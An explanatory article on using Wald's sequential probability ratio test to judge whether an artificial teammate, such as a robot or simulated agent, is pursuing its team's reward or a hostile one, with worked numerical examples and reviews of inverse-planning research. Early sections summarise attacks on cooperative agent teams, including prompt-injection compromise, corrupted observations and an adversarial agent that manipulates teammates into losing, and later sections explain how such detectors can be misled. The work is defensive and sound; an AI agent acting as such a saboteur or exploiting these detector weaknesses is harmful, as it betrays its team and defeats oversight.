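# Sequential testing of whether a teammate is working for or against its team

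## What is being tested when a teammate's objective is in doubt?

Sequential testing is a branch of statistics for data that arrive one piece at a time. After each piece, the observer either reaches a verdict or waits for the next one, so the amount of data used depends on how the evidence turns out. A member of a team can judge a teammate this way, because each of the teammate's actions is a small piece of evidence about whether it is working for or against the team. The teams here consist of artificial agents, such as robots, players in simulated games and cooperating programs, whose designers can write down exactly what each agent should be trying to achieve.

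Suppose two robots carry parts together across a factory floor, and an intruder may have taken over the controller of one of them. The suspect robot still lifts its end and answers messages, but in the last few minutes it has also gone the long way round a pallet and cracked a crate by setting it down hard. Its partner, the observer, has to judge it by its actions, because the observer can't inspect the controller and has little reason to trust messages that an intruder could have sent.

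Computer scientists use the term "Byzantine" for this kind of failure, in which the affected machine keeps running and looks functional. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) lists several causes, including ordinary malfunction, deliberate departure from the joint plan, and silent compromise through prompt injection (an attacker plants text that a language model then reads as an instruction). The standard defence, filtering out corrupted messages, isn't enough here because the harm comes from the machine's actions, which screening can't undo. The 2026 paper's response is to build a team that can cope without identifying the compromised member. A sequential test instead tries to determine whether a particular teammate is compromised. This is useful in practice because the team can then promptly evict that agent, or the others can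 change how they act around it, as Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023) explain in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

### Two rewards the teammate might be pursuing

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical score. A *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the robots are, what they are holding and which bays are empty. An *action* is what one agent does at one step, such as lifting, turning or waiting. A *reward* is a number that scores what happened, such as plus one for a delivered part and minus five for a broken one. In a cooperative team, every agent receives the same reward, R. A *policy* gives the probability that an agent chooses each action in each state.

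The remaining term is *action value*, written Q. Q(s,a) is the total future reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, with distant rewards usually counting a little less than near ones. Q matters because sabotage may not reduce the reward at the moment it happens. If a robot parks across an aisle, the immediate reward is zero, but Q is low because every delivery for the next ten minutes is late. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a study of how to attack such teams, likewise points out that a wrong action helps the adversary only if it affects long-term reward.

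The test chooses between two hypotheses about the robot teammate. The cooperative hypothesis, H0, is that the teammate acts to raise the team's reward R. The adversarial hypothesis, H1, is that it acts to raise some stated reward opposed to R. The simplest opposed reward is −R, under which every gain for the team is an equal loss for the adversary. Kazari and colleagues define their adversary this way. An action with a high Q under R tends to have a low Q under −R, so the two hypotheses predict different behaviour.

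The opposition can be milder than that. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, give each agent a numbered type. Type 0 maximises the team's reward, type 1 minimises it, and the types in between pursue other rewards. They also measure an adversary's severity as the team reward it destroys divided by the most that any adversary in its position could destroy while the other agents follow their normal policies. In *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), the adversary maximises a reward of its own while the other agents maximise the team average. Any of these rewards can serve as H1 if it conflicts with R. The tester has to specify which reward, though, because the hypothesis that a teammate is hostile in some unspecified way doesn't predict any particular action.

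There is some evidence that a reward function can capture something as social as helping. In *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (2021), an agent cooperates because its own reward includes its estimate of what the other agent wants. Other formulas produce other relations, such as conflict or exchange, and human viewers recognised the intended relation in the resulting behaviour. Cognitive scientists have worked on the reverse problem of how people infer the relation from behaviour. In *Help or Hinder* (2009), Ullman, Baker and colleagues start from the finding that even young infants can tell whether one agent is helping another up a hill or hindering it. They model this judgement as inverse planning, which means reasoning back from an action to the goal that would make it sensible.

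H1 does not specify whose reward it refers to. The 2020 attack study first trained a policy to minimise the team's reward, then altered one agent's observations so that the agent picked the harmful actions. This left the agent's own objective unchanged but did almost as much damage as controlling the agent directly. An observer who sees only actions can't tell these cases apart, so H1 is best read as a claim about which reward the actions serve, regardless of who chose them.

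### Incompetent, unusual or opposed

The cracked crate could mean that the robot is bad at its job, is behaving oddly, or is trying to wreck the delivery. People easily confuse these explanations, but each requires different evidence.

An incompetent teammate either pursues the right reward badly, perhaps because its gripper has worn down, or has no effective goal at all. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (2023) separates the second kind of incompetence from hostility in the models an agent might hold of its teammate. The "opposite goals" model reverses the sign of the true reward, while the "no goals" model has no reward and behaves at random. The two become distinguishable over time because a random agent helps by accident fairly often, while an agent with the reversed reward helps mainly by mistake.

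*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how agents in a combat game behaved under several kinds of attack. When the attack corrupted what the agents observed, they seemed to be trying to play normally, but their actions became chaotic. The attack had only made the best action less probable, so they switched to second-best actions that sometimes worked. When the attack flipped the sign of the larger rewards, the agents ran from their enemies. They avoided both dealing serious damage and dying, because a dead agent collects no reward. An agent under a trained adversarial policy hid behind its teammates, affected their decisions until they lost, then walked forward and died.

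The fleeing agents were competently pursuing the wrong reward, though a casual viewer might take them for weak players. The fleeing agents and the hiding agent both hurt their team but behaved nothing alike, which is another reason for H1 to name a specific reward.

An observer can measure how unusual a teammate's behaviour is by comparing it with a record of normal behaviour, without any theory of the adversary. Kazari and colleagues train a neural network to predict a teammate's next action. For each action the teammate takes, they compute the log of the ratio of its predicted probability to that of the most likely action. They average this over a recent window and flag the teammate if the average falls below a threshold. The calculation doesn't use the adversary's reward. It will give a low score to a robot that finds a cleverer route to the loading bay and a high score to a saboteur whose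 harmful moves are ones that honest robots also make fairly often.

In practice, abnormality and harm go together to some extent. Kazari and Dán cite earlier experiments in which attacks with more impact also looked more abnormal to the other agents. So an anomaly detector may well catch saboteurs, but its alarm only means that the teammate has stopped acting as it did in training.

A sequential test of H0 against H1 checks only whether the teammate is pursuing the opposed reward. It compares how probable each action is under the two hypotheses, so a clumsy or strange action does not change the result if a cooperative teammate and a saboteur would be equally likely to take it.

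### Two errors and a delay

The observer can be wrong in two ways. The *false accusation rate*, α, is the probability of declaring a cooperative teammate adversarial. The *miss rate*, β, is the probability of declaring an adversarial teammate cooperative. In the factory, a false accusation removes a cooperative robot and leaves its partner to carry the parts alone, while a miss leaves an adversarial robot in charge of half of every crate.

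A test also has a *detection delay*, the number of actions it observes before declaring an adversarial teammate adversarial. An extra observation in a laboratory takes a little time or material, but here it also gives the saboteur another chance to crack a crate.

The obvious test is to watch a number of actions chosen in advance, perhaps fifty, and then decide. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* reproduces a passage in which the statistician Abraham Wald notes that, for a fixed number of observations, one can make α or β as small as one likes, but not both. An observer who wants both to be small therefore has to commit to a long test and watch all of it, even in easy cases. If the suspect robot smashes the first ten crates, watching forty more actions will hardly change anyone's mind, and the robot may smash forty more crates in the meantime.

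Sequential analysis began with the same complaint about weapons tests. During the Second World War, the US Navy compared projectile designs over a fixed number of paired firings, say 1,000. Captain Garret Schuyler told the statistician W. Allen Wallis that an experienced officer would often see the answer after a few hundred. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman couldn't fully solve the problem, so they took it to Wald. By Wallis's account in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), Wald first guessed that sequential tests would be weaker than existing ones, then phoned a day later to say they were stronger. Freeman, in *Abraham Wald* (2008), dates the general solution to 1943 and says the US government kept Wald's report classified until after the war.

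Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) defines a sequential test as one in which the observer, after each observation, accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, or takes another observation. His own version, the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), adds up the evidence and stops when the sum crosses an upper or a lower threshold.

Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, compared the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) with the best fixed-length test in a model where the evidence is a steady drift under random noise. The SPRT needed 51% fewer observations on average when both error rates were 5%, and 58% fewer when both were 1%. When the two error rates are equal, the saving is always between 36% and 75%, and it grows as the error rates fall.

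That lower limit disappears when the error rates are unequal. If both rates are very small but unequal, the average saving can shrink almost to nothing under whichever hypothesis takes longer to confirm. This matters for teams because there is no particular reason to expect a false accusation and a miss to be equally harmful. A test on discrete robot actions will also depart somewhat from the smooth model, so the percentages are only a guide to the size of the effect.

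### A teammate with two options

In a simplified version of the factory, the teammate can take either a helpful action at each decision point, such as moving the part to the right bay, or a harmful one, such as moving it to the wrong bay. Three kinds of teammate differ only in how often they take each action.

| Teammate | Probability of the helpful action | Probability of the harmful action |
|---|---|---|
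| Cooperative | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Outright saboteur | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Partial saboteur | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The cooperative robot is imperfect and does harm one time in five, while the outright saboteur does harm four times in five. The partial saboteur does slightly more harm than good, either because it might have a milder reward than −R or because it might pursue −R unreliably. H0 is always the cooperative robot, and H1 can be either saboteur. These numbers are invented. For a real agent, they would be calculated from its Q values with a formula that makes better actions more probable.

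No single action can prove a robot's objective, because all three robots sometimes help and sometimes harm, so the observer has to judge by the pattern of actions. Every decision point presents the same choice with the same probabilities, which rarely happens in real tasks.

The example also assumes, as Kazari and Dán do, that the teammate's objective stays the same for the whole episode (one run of the task from start to finish). The assumption fails if an intruder seizes the robot's controller halfway through, and the robot's earlier good behaviour then counts in the intruder's favour.

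The observer must also see what the teammate does. Full visibility is a fairly strong assumption on a factory floor with corners and shelving. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* does not make this assumption, and its learner never estimates which actions the agents actually executed.

Finally, the observer must specify both hypotheses before the first observation. Otherwise it could invent a hostile reward to fit whatever the robot did, and almost any history would look like sabotage. But the observer may specify the wrong adversary. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* states that when the truth lies between the two hypotheses, the SPRT can take longer on average than a fixed-length test. A partial saboteur lies between them if the observer has prepared only for an outright one. So does a broken robot that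 helps or harms at random. At 0.5, it is halfway between 0.8 and 0.2, and if the observer has set α and β equal, the test is equally likely to reach either verdict.

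## How does an action become evidence about a teammate's reward?

A reward is a scoring rule, so it doesn't by itself predict what a robot will do next. An observer testing H0 against H1 needs the probability of each action under both hypotheses. Deriving those probabilities from rewards takes a few steps, each of which adds an assumption about the teammate.

### From a reward to a probability

Suppose the factory robot stands at a junction with a part and can take it either to the right bay or to the wrong one. The observer starts by computing the action value Q of each option:

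Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

Here γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Say the calculation gives 10 for the right bay and 8 for the wrong one.

If a cooperative robot always picked the action with the highest Q, H0 would give the wrong bay a probability of zero, and a single slip would rule out cooperation for good. Real robots slip. Researchers therefore usually assume a *softmax policy*, under which better actions are more probable but no action is impossible:

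P(a | s) = exp(κQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(κQ(s,a′))

The sum over every available action a′ makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter κ sets how reliably the robot picks its better actions. At κ = 0 it chooses at random, and as κ grows it gets closer to always choosing the best action.

With two actions, the formula gives odds of exp(κ × gap) for the better action over the worse one, where the gap is the difference between their Q-values. The gap at the junction is 2. The cooperative robot in the running example has a κ of 0.693, so κ × gap is 1.386, which is ln 4. The odds are therefore four to one, and the robot picks the right bay with probability 0.8. The value of κ depends on the units of the reward, so a designer who multiplies every reward by ten has to divide κ by ten to describe the same robot.

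For H1, the observer repeats the calculation with the reward −R. The Q-values become −10 for the right bay and −8 for the wrong bay, so the wrong bay is now the better option and the probability of choosing the right bay drops to 0.2.

Negating the reward just flips the signs of the Q-values in this example, but only because every decision point offers the same choice, whatever the robot did before. In a longer task, a cooperative robot would follow a bad move by repairing the damage, while a saboteur would follow it with another bad move. The value of what comes next would then differ in more than its sign, so the observer would have to plan separately under −R. Action penalties also break the symmetry. *Theory-based Social Goal Inference* (Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2008) models agents that either approach or avoid each other, with exactly opposite rewards for distance. Both kinds of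 agent receive the same penalty for moving, so an avoider's policy isn't the exact reverse of an approacher's. The same would be true of a saboteur robot that tries to save its battery.

### From a probability to evidence

The observer now compares the two probabilities of the action that the teammate actually took. The *log-likelihood ratio* is

ln [ P(action | H1) / P(action | H0) ]

and a positive value counts against the teammate. The unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Logarithms are convenient because the evidence from successive actions then adds up, where the ratios themselves would multiply.

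Let H1 be the hypothesis that the teammate is an outright saboteur. A harmful action has probability 0.8 under H1 and 0.2 under H0, so it adds ln 4, or 1.386 nats, to the log-likelihood ratio of H1 to H0. A helpful action subtracts the same amount. One helpful action therefore cancels one harmful one, and the observer only has to track the number of harmful actions minus the number of helpful ones.

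With the partial saboteur as H1, a harmful action adds ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.099 nats, while a helpful one subtracts only 0.693, because even a partial saboteur helps fairly often. Suppose the robot harms, helps, harms, harms and helps. The sum is 1.386 nats if H1 is the outright saboteur and 1.910 if H1 is the partial one. The evidence for the partial saboteur is stronger because an outright saboteur helps only one time in five, and this robot helped twice.

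In this two-action, mirror-image case, the evidence from an action is κ times the Q-gap, with a plus or minus sign. An action is therefore strong evidence about the teammate when one option is worth much more than the other and the teammate is competent. If the two options are worth about the same, or the teammate acts almost at random, the action is ambiguous and the sum barely changes.

The ratio doesn't account for how common saboteurs are, but an observer who has an estimate can multiply the ratio by the starting odds. If one robot in a hundred is compromised, those odds are 1 to 99, and one harmful action raises the probability of sabotage to only about 4%. Five harmful actions in a row raise it to about 91%.

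### Why luck and the other robots drop out

To compute the ratio, the observer mostly doesn't need to model the other things that affect what happens to a crate. For example, the floor may be slippery, the robot's partner may let go early, or a forklift may get in the way.

Consider everything the observer has seen up to some moment: the starting state, every action of the suspect, every action of the other agents, and every state that resulted. The probability of that history under a hypothesis H is

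P(first state) × Π [ P(suspect's action | state, H) × P(others' actions | history so far) × P(next state | state and all actions) ]

where Π means multiplying over all time steps. Now divide the H1 version by the H0 version. The starting state has the same probability in both. So do the transition probabilities, because physics works the same way whoever controls the robot. The other agents' actions also have the same probability in both, provided that those agents respond only to the history and not to some private knowledge of who is compromised. All of these factors cancel, which leaves the product of the suspect's own action probabilities under H1, divided by the same product under H0.

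The observer can even change its own behaviour as it grows suspicious. Its suspicion comes from the observed history, which is the same in both versions, so its reactions cancel as well. Bad luck doesn't count against the robot either. If the robot chose to set the crate down carefully and it cracked anyway, only the choice is evidence, and it counts in the robot's favour.

The argument depends on three conditions. First, the suspect and the others must choose their actions independently given the history. Baker and colleagues also assume this when they multiply the two agents' action probabilities. Second, the others must not be accomplices, because an accomplice behaves differently under H1. Third, the observer must see the actions themselves.

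Suppose the observer can't see how the robot sets a crate down and only learns whether it broke. Suppose also that a helpful set-down breaks one crate in ten and a harmful one breaks half. A broken crate then has probability 0.18 under H0 and 0.42 under the outright version of H1, so it adds 0.847 nats of evidence for H1, compared with 1.386 for seeing the harmful action. An intact crate subtracts only 0.346. The breakage rates no longer cancel in the likelihood ratio, so an error in them changes the evidence.

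Even when transition probabilities and teammates' policies cancel from the ratio, they still matter because the observer used them to calculate Q. For example, the observer can't tell how bad it is to block an aisle without knowing who else needs it.

### How well this matches human judgement

Ullman and colleagues built a model of helping and hindering along these lines and compared it with what people see. In their model, a social agent's reward is

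(weight) × (the other agent's expected reward) − (cost of its own action)

The social agent is a helper if the weight is positive and a hinderer if it is negative. It plans with a model of how the other agent will act, and chooses its actions by softmax. An observer then uses Bayes' rule to infer goals from the actions it sees. It starts with equal probabilities for every goal, multiplies each by the probability of the observed actions under that goal, and rescales the results so they sum to one. The observer infers both agents' goals together, so it doesn't need to know beforehand what the other agent wants.

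The experiment used short animations of two agents, Large and Small, in a maze containing a flower and a tree. Small's goal was always to reach one of the two objects, and its moves failed about 40% of the time. Large's moves never failed. It could push Small around, and in half of the scenarios it could also push a boulder. Its goal was to reach the flower, reach the tree, help Small or hinder Small. Twenty adults watched 24 scenarios, each shown in full and in three shortened versions, for a total of 96 clips. The researchers placed the cuts before and after the actions that revealed Large's goal. After each clip, viewers picked one goal for Large and rated their confidence.

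The rival was a cue-based model that did not represent planning. It used ten visual features, such as Large's distance from Small and whether that distance was shrinking, and the researchers fitted it to the viewers' own answers. Overall it did nearly as well as inverse planning, with a correlation of 0.77 against 0.83, but the gap varied by goal.

| Large's goal | Inverse planning | Cue-based model |
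|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The cues worked better for object goals, since an agent that wants a flower moves towards it. They also distinguished social goals from object goals, but they couldn't separate helping from hindering. In many clips where people were very confident of one or the other, the cue-based model gave both a probability near 0.5. In one scenario, Large wandered over both objects and then stepped off one of them into Small's path. That single step was strong evidence of hindering for people and the inverse-planning model, but the cue-based model still didn't favor either goal eight frames later.

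It also transferred badly. Its correlation with human judgements fell to 0.42 when the researchers fitted it to scenarios without a boulder and tested it on scenarios with one. By contrast, the inverse-planning model and the viewers favoured the same goal in 23 of 24 scenarios after the full videos.

This matters for the teammate problem because the task there is to tell helping from hindering, even though a saboteur stays as close to the work as an honest robot and handles the same crates. But the correlations measure agreement with the judgments of twenty people, which can be wrong. The researchers also chose the range of reward parameters to fit the stimuli, so 0.83 is probably a little too high.

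The model's inferences sometimes differed from the viewers' judgments early in a clip. In one case, Large pushed Small a step towards the flower and then left for the tree. Viewers thought the push was helpful, but under the model it did not count as evidence of helping, because Small was already so close that a helper could have stayed put and saved the effort. They differed because the model evaluates an action by comparing it with the alternatives.

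An experiment by Baker and colleagues shows that people's interpretation of a movement depends on the available alternatives. They showed 20 people two dots, Red and Green, moving in a walled grid, and sometimes kept the movements identical while shifting a gap in the wall. When Red had an exit behind it and moved towards Green anyway, people were confident that Red's goal was to approach Green. Without that exit, they were unsure, because Red might have had to go that way to escape. Similarly, how to interpret a robot driving past the right bay depends on whether the bay was open.

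What an action shows about an agent's goals also depends on what the agent knows. Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013), in *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, showed puppet plays to 90 ten-month-old infants. A lion repeatedly grasped one of two toys, then lost access to both. Two elephants took turns opening doors, one to the toy the lion had been choosing and one to the other toy. When the elephants had watched the lion choose, 24 of 30 infants later reached for the elephant that opened the door to the chosen toy. When the elephants had been offstage, only 14 of 30 did. The figure was also 14 of 30 when the lion had shown no preference because it had only one toy to grasp. The door-opening was the same throughout, and the infants' choices fit a model in which an elephant can help only if it knows what the lion wants.

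The wider evidence from infants is weaker than it looked in 2013. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a replication across many laboratories, used the older display in which one character pushes another up or down a hill, and found that 49.34% of infants preferred the helper, which is about chance level. That study didn't test the elephants and doors, and infants might notice hindering without preferring the helper. Still, it would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from 30 infants per condition. The likelihood calculation doesn't depend on whether infants can do it.

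A robot that takes a part to a full bay because nobody told it the bay was full has done nothing hostile. The observer should therefore compute Q from what the teammate believed, or sum over the possible beliefs if it doesn't know. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) does this in a treasure-hunt game, inferring an agent's goal and beliefs together from a softmax likelihood. Human players watched the other agent slightly longer than the model did. The researchers suggest that people were allowing for a possible mistake in the agent's last move.

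### When H1 covers several opposed rewards

An observer will rarely know which hostile reward to expect. It may suspect an outright saboteur, a partial one, or one that only cares about delaying a particular customer. H1 can cover all of these if the observer gives each reward a weight before it starts watching, with the weights adding up to one. The probability of a history under H1 is then the weighted average of its probabilities under the separate rewards.

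If the two saboteurs in the running example each have a weight of one half, a first harmful action has probability (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7 under H1 and 0.2 under H0, so it adds ln 3.5 = 1.253 nats of evidence for H1. A second harmful action adds 1.273 nats, because the first made the outright saboteur more likely than the partial one. If the first action had been helpful, the weight would have shifted toward the partial saboteur, and a harmful second action would have added only 1.204 nats. With two possible saboteurs, the evidence from an action depends on the actions before it, which complicates the arithmetic of stopping rules.

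The observer should average over whole histories. If it instead averages at each step with the original half-and-half weights, it is testing for a robot that picks a new hostile reward before every action.

Averaging loses fairly little evidence. The average can't be smaller than the true reward's contribution to it, so an observer that gave the true reward weight w loses at most ln(1/w) nats compared with one that knew the true reward from the start. With two equally weighted rewards, the loss is at most 0.693 nats. With twenty, it's at most 3.0 nats, a little more than the evidence from two harmful actions by the outright saboteur.

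Skipping the weights and using whichever hostile reward fits best in hindsight biases the evidence towards guilt, whatever the robot does. For a single action in the example, this would give harm a probability of 0.8 (from the outright saboteur) and help a probability of 0.4 (from the partial one). These add up to 1.2, so no agent could act with these probabilities.

Ullman and colleagues average in this way over how strongly an agent wants an object and how much it cares about the other agent. Averaging can change how strongly the data favour one model over another. Hamlin and colleagues compared their model with a rival in which infants ignore whether the elephants had seen the lion choose. With the rival fixed to predict that about 75% of infants would choose the first elephant even when it had been offstage, the data favoured their own model by 187 to 1. When they averaged over every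 strength of preference from 50% to 100%, the ratio fell to 5.8 to 1 on the same data. It fell because only 14 of the 30 infants chose the first elephant, and a rival that allows for very weak preferences fits that result better.

If H1 includes saboteurs that do almost no harm, a cooperative robot's good behaviour is only weak evidence against H1, because those saboteurs would have behaved in nearly the same way.

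### A single dial from friend to foe

*Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) replaces the list of rewards with one number, λ, for the other party's attitude towards the agent. The other party weights its default behaviour by exp(λU), where U is the agent's payoff. A positive λ shifts it towards actions that help the agent, and a negative λ towards actions that hurt the agent. At λ = 0 it ignores the agent's interests. The size of λ sets how far it can depart from its default.

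They illustrate this with four slot machines, each of which secretly places a reward behind one of two arms. An agent that commits to one arm for 500 rounds and then to the other is easy to predict. By their formula, it collects the reward about 72% of the time from the friendly machine (λ = 1), 50% from the indifferent one (λ = 0), 28% from the adversarial one (λ = −1) and 13% from the very adversarial one (λ = −2). An agent that flips a fair coin each round collects the reward half the time from all four, because a machine can't help or hurt an agent whose choices it can't predict. How much an observer learns about the other party therefore depends partly on the observer's own actions.

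If the default is to choose each action with equal probability, λ is κ with a plus or minus sign, and the robots in the running example lie on one line.

| Teammate | λ × Q-gap | Probability of helping | Evidence from a harmful action | Evidence from a helpful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 1.386 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 0.5 | +0.916 | −0.470 |
| Partial saboteur | −0.405 | 0.4 | +1.099 | −0.693 |
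| Outright saboteur | −1.386 | 0.2 | +1.386 | −1.386 |

The evidence columns compare each robot with the cooperative one, in nats. The attitude changes smoothly down the table, so an observer could estimate λ instead of choosing between two hypotheses. Ortega and Legg propose this, using the model as the likelihood for λ. But their theory covers a single round of play, and they note that learning from repeated rounds needs extra assumptions, such as that the attitude stays fixed.

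A single parameter, λ, mixes up motive and skill. It is near zero for a well-meaning but incompetent robot, and also for a skilled robot that doesn't care. The partial saboteur's λ of −0.405 could come from mild malice or from clumsy malice, and its choices at the junction don't distinguish the two. Ullman and colleagues separate motive from skill by giving the agent a penalty for its own actions. An agent that accepts a large penalty in order to hinder must care about hindering, even if it is clumsy.

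### What happens when the model of the teammate is wrong

Every increment depends on κ and the Q-values, so the observer has to estimate or assume both. The human studies mostly set κ by convention. Ullman and colleagues used 2, following earlier work, and Baker and colleagues used 1 as a default. Setting κ this way is fine for comparing two theories of human judgement, but it is riskier when the result is used to accuse a teammate.

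Suppose κ times the gap is ln 2, so that cooperative robots help two times in three and saboteurs one time in three, but the observer believes it is ln 4. Each action then provides 0.693 nats of evidence, but the observer counts it as 1.386. When harmful actions outnumber helpful ones by five, the observer computes odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of sabotage, but the correct odds are 32 to 1.

The error can also make a cooperative robot look like a saboteur. Suppose the observer is testing for the partial saboteur, and a cooperative robot has a worn gripper, so it helps only 60% of the time. Its average action now adds 0.4 × 1.099 − 0.6 × 0.693, or about 0.02 nats, to the sum. Evidence against the robot slowly builds up, even though it's doing its best for the team. An observer can guard against this by measuring κ on robots it trusts, or by averaging over several values of κ under both hypotheses,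 as it does over rewards.

Errors in Q are worse because they can flip the sign of the evidence from individual actions. If an aisle is blocked and only the suspect knows, the suspect's sensible detour looks like stalling. The observer adds 1.386 nats when it should subtract them, and it will repeat the mistake at every detour.

The softmax formula also gets the pattern of mistakes wrong. It treats each action as an independent draw, so a competent agent errs occasionally and recovers immediately. Real mistakes often happen in planning and then last for a while. Suppose the robot misreads a label once and drives ten steps towards the wrong bay. An observer who scores each step as a separate harmful choice accumulates 13.9 nats of evidence, or odds of about a million to one. If the robot made one decision and then carried it out, the whole drive provides only 1.386 nats, or odds of four to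 one.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent's mistakes as the result of limited planning. The agent searches ahead until a randomly drawn budget runs out, follows the partial plan it has found, and then searches again. The observer keeps a set of guesses about the agent's goal and current plan, and drops or extends them as it sees new actions. This lets the observer infer the goal even when the attempt fails. In one maze, an agent trying to reach a blue gem uses its only key on the first door and can't open the next one, but the observer still infers that the blue gem was its goal.

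A pilot study compared the planning model with a softmax version on ten such paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The planning model's inferences correlated at 0.89 with those of human viewers, and the softmax version's at 0.51. When an agent turned back after a wrong turn, the softmax version kept favoring the old goal because it treats undoing a step as just another plausible slip. The pilot had only eight viewers, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight, though the reason for the gap is clear enough.

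The planning model's advantage in raw accuracy is less clear. A softmax baseline that was given the observed paths in advance was often better at picking the right goal. No observer could have that information while watching, and a baseline without it did far worse in the larger tasks, mainly because it couldn't finish computing its Q-values.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their model on agents that didn't plan in the way it assumed. Three-quarters of the way through a path in the gem maze, it ranked the true goal first 73% of the time when its assumptions were right. That fell to 53% when the agent gave up searching sooner than assumed, and rose to 90% when the agent had a better sense of distance than assumed. In a block-stacking task, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when agents had a much cruder sense of progress than assumed. Accuracy fell partly because the goals of erratic agents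 are hard to infer under any model. These tests involved identifying which gem or word an agent was after. Telling a clumsy teammate from a hostile one is likely to be harder, because a teammate pursuing R badly enough can act just like one pursuing −R well.

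## When has the observer seen enough to decide?

An observer that keeps a running sum of log-likelihood ratios must decide how far the sum has to move before it accuses the teammate or stops watching. The SPRT in Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* uses two thresholds on the sum, which the observer computes from the error rates it will accept.

### The rule

The observer picks a target false accusation rate α and a target miss rate β, which should depend on what each mistake costs. It then does the following:

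1. Start the sum at zero.
2. After each action, add ln [ P(action | H1) / P(action | H0) ].
3. If the sum is at or above ln((1−β)/α), declare the teammate adversarial and stop.
4. If the sum is at or below ln(β/(1−α)), declare the teammate cooperative and stop.
5. Otherwise, watch another action.

With a false-accusation rate of α = 0.01 and a miss rate of β = 0.05, the upper threshold is ln 95 = 4.55 and the lower one is ln(0.05/0.99) = −2.99. An accusation needs more evidence than a clearance because the observer tolerates a higher rate of misses than of false accusations.

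When H1 is the outright saboteur, each harmful action adds 1.386 to the sum and each helpful action subtracts 1.386. The observer accuses the robot once harmful actions outnumber helpful ones by four, because a lead of three gives 4.159, just short of the threshold. It clears the robot once helpful actions outnumber harmful ones by three, because a lead of two gives −2.773, also just short.

Suppose the robot harms, helps, harms, harms and helps, as in the earlier example, and then harms three more times.

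| Action | Sum if H1 is the outright saboteur | Sum if H1 is the partial saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm | 1.386 | 1.099 |
| 2. Help | 0 | 0.405 |
| 3. Harm | 1.386 | 1.504 |
| 4. Harm | 2.773 | 2.603 |
| 5. Help | 1.386 | 1.910 |
| 6. Harm | 2.773 | 3.008 |
| 7. Harm | 4.159 | 4.107 |
| 8. Harm | 5.545 | 5.205 |

Under either version of H1, the observer accuses the robot after the eighth action. If the robot's first three actions had all been helpful, an observer testing for the outright saboteur would have cleared it after the third. An outright saboteur begins that way 0.8% of the time (0.2³), which is about half of its total chance of being cleared.

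### Why the thresholds limit the errors

Without the logarithms, it's easier to see why the rule works. The observer accuses the teammate when the likelihood ratio reaches B = (1−β)/α, which is 95 here, and clears them when it drops to A = β/(1−α), which is about 0.05. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a short proof of the bounds.

Take any history that ends in an accusation. Its probability under H1 is at least B times its probability under H0, because that is the condition for accusing. Adding up all such histories gives

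P(accuse | H1) ≥ B × P(accuse | H0)

Call the test's actual error rates α′ and β′, to distinguish them from the targets. The probability on the right is α′, and the probability on the left is at most 1−β′, so

α′ ≤ (1−β′)/B

The same argument for histories that end in a clearance gives

β′ ≤ A(1−α′)

Substituting the values of A and B shows that α′ is at most α/(1−β) and β′ is at most β/(1−α). In the example, these limits are 1.05% and 5.05%. It also follows that α′ + β′ can't exceed α + β, so at most one error rate can be above its target.

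These are inequalities because the ratio usually jumps past a threshold instead of landing on it. Statisticians call this *overshoot*. In the factory example, the ratio is multiplied or divided by 4 at each action, so the observer always accuses at exactly 4⁴ = 256 and clears at exactly 1/4³ = 1/64. If we use those two values in place of B and A, there is no overshoot, and the inequalities become equations:

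α′ = (1−β′)/256 and β′ = (1−α′)/64

The solution is α′ = 63/16,383, or 0.38%, and β′ = 255/16,383, or 1.6%. (The equations also require that the test always ends. The lecture notes prove that it does when the observations are independent and identically distributed.)

Both rates are well below their targets of 1% and 5% because the observer watches longer than the targets require. The observer can't do much about this, since the threshold for an accusation must be a whole number of net harmful actions. Lowering the threshold from four to three would raise the false accusation rate to 1.5%, above the 1% target.

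Overshoot can also push an error rate above its target. If the observer chooses α = 0.05 and β = 0.20, B is exactly 16 and A is 0.21. The observer accuses at two net harmful actions, where the ratio equals B and there is no overshoot, and clears at two net helpful ones, where the ratio is 1/16, far below A. Both actual error rates are then 1/17, or 5.9%, which is well below the 20% target for misses but above the 5% target for false accusations. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, warn that Wald's thresholds guarantee neither the target error rates nor the shortest possible test. They modify the running ratio to prevent overshoot. Their method guarantees both error rates and, in their simulations, needed fewer observations than Wald's version.

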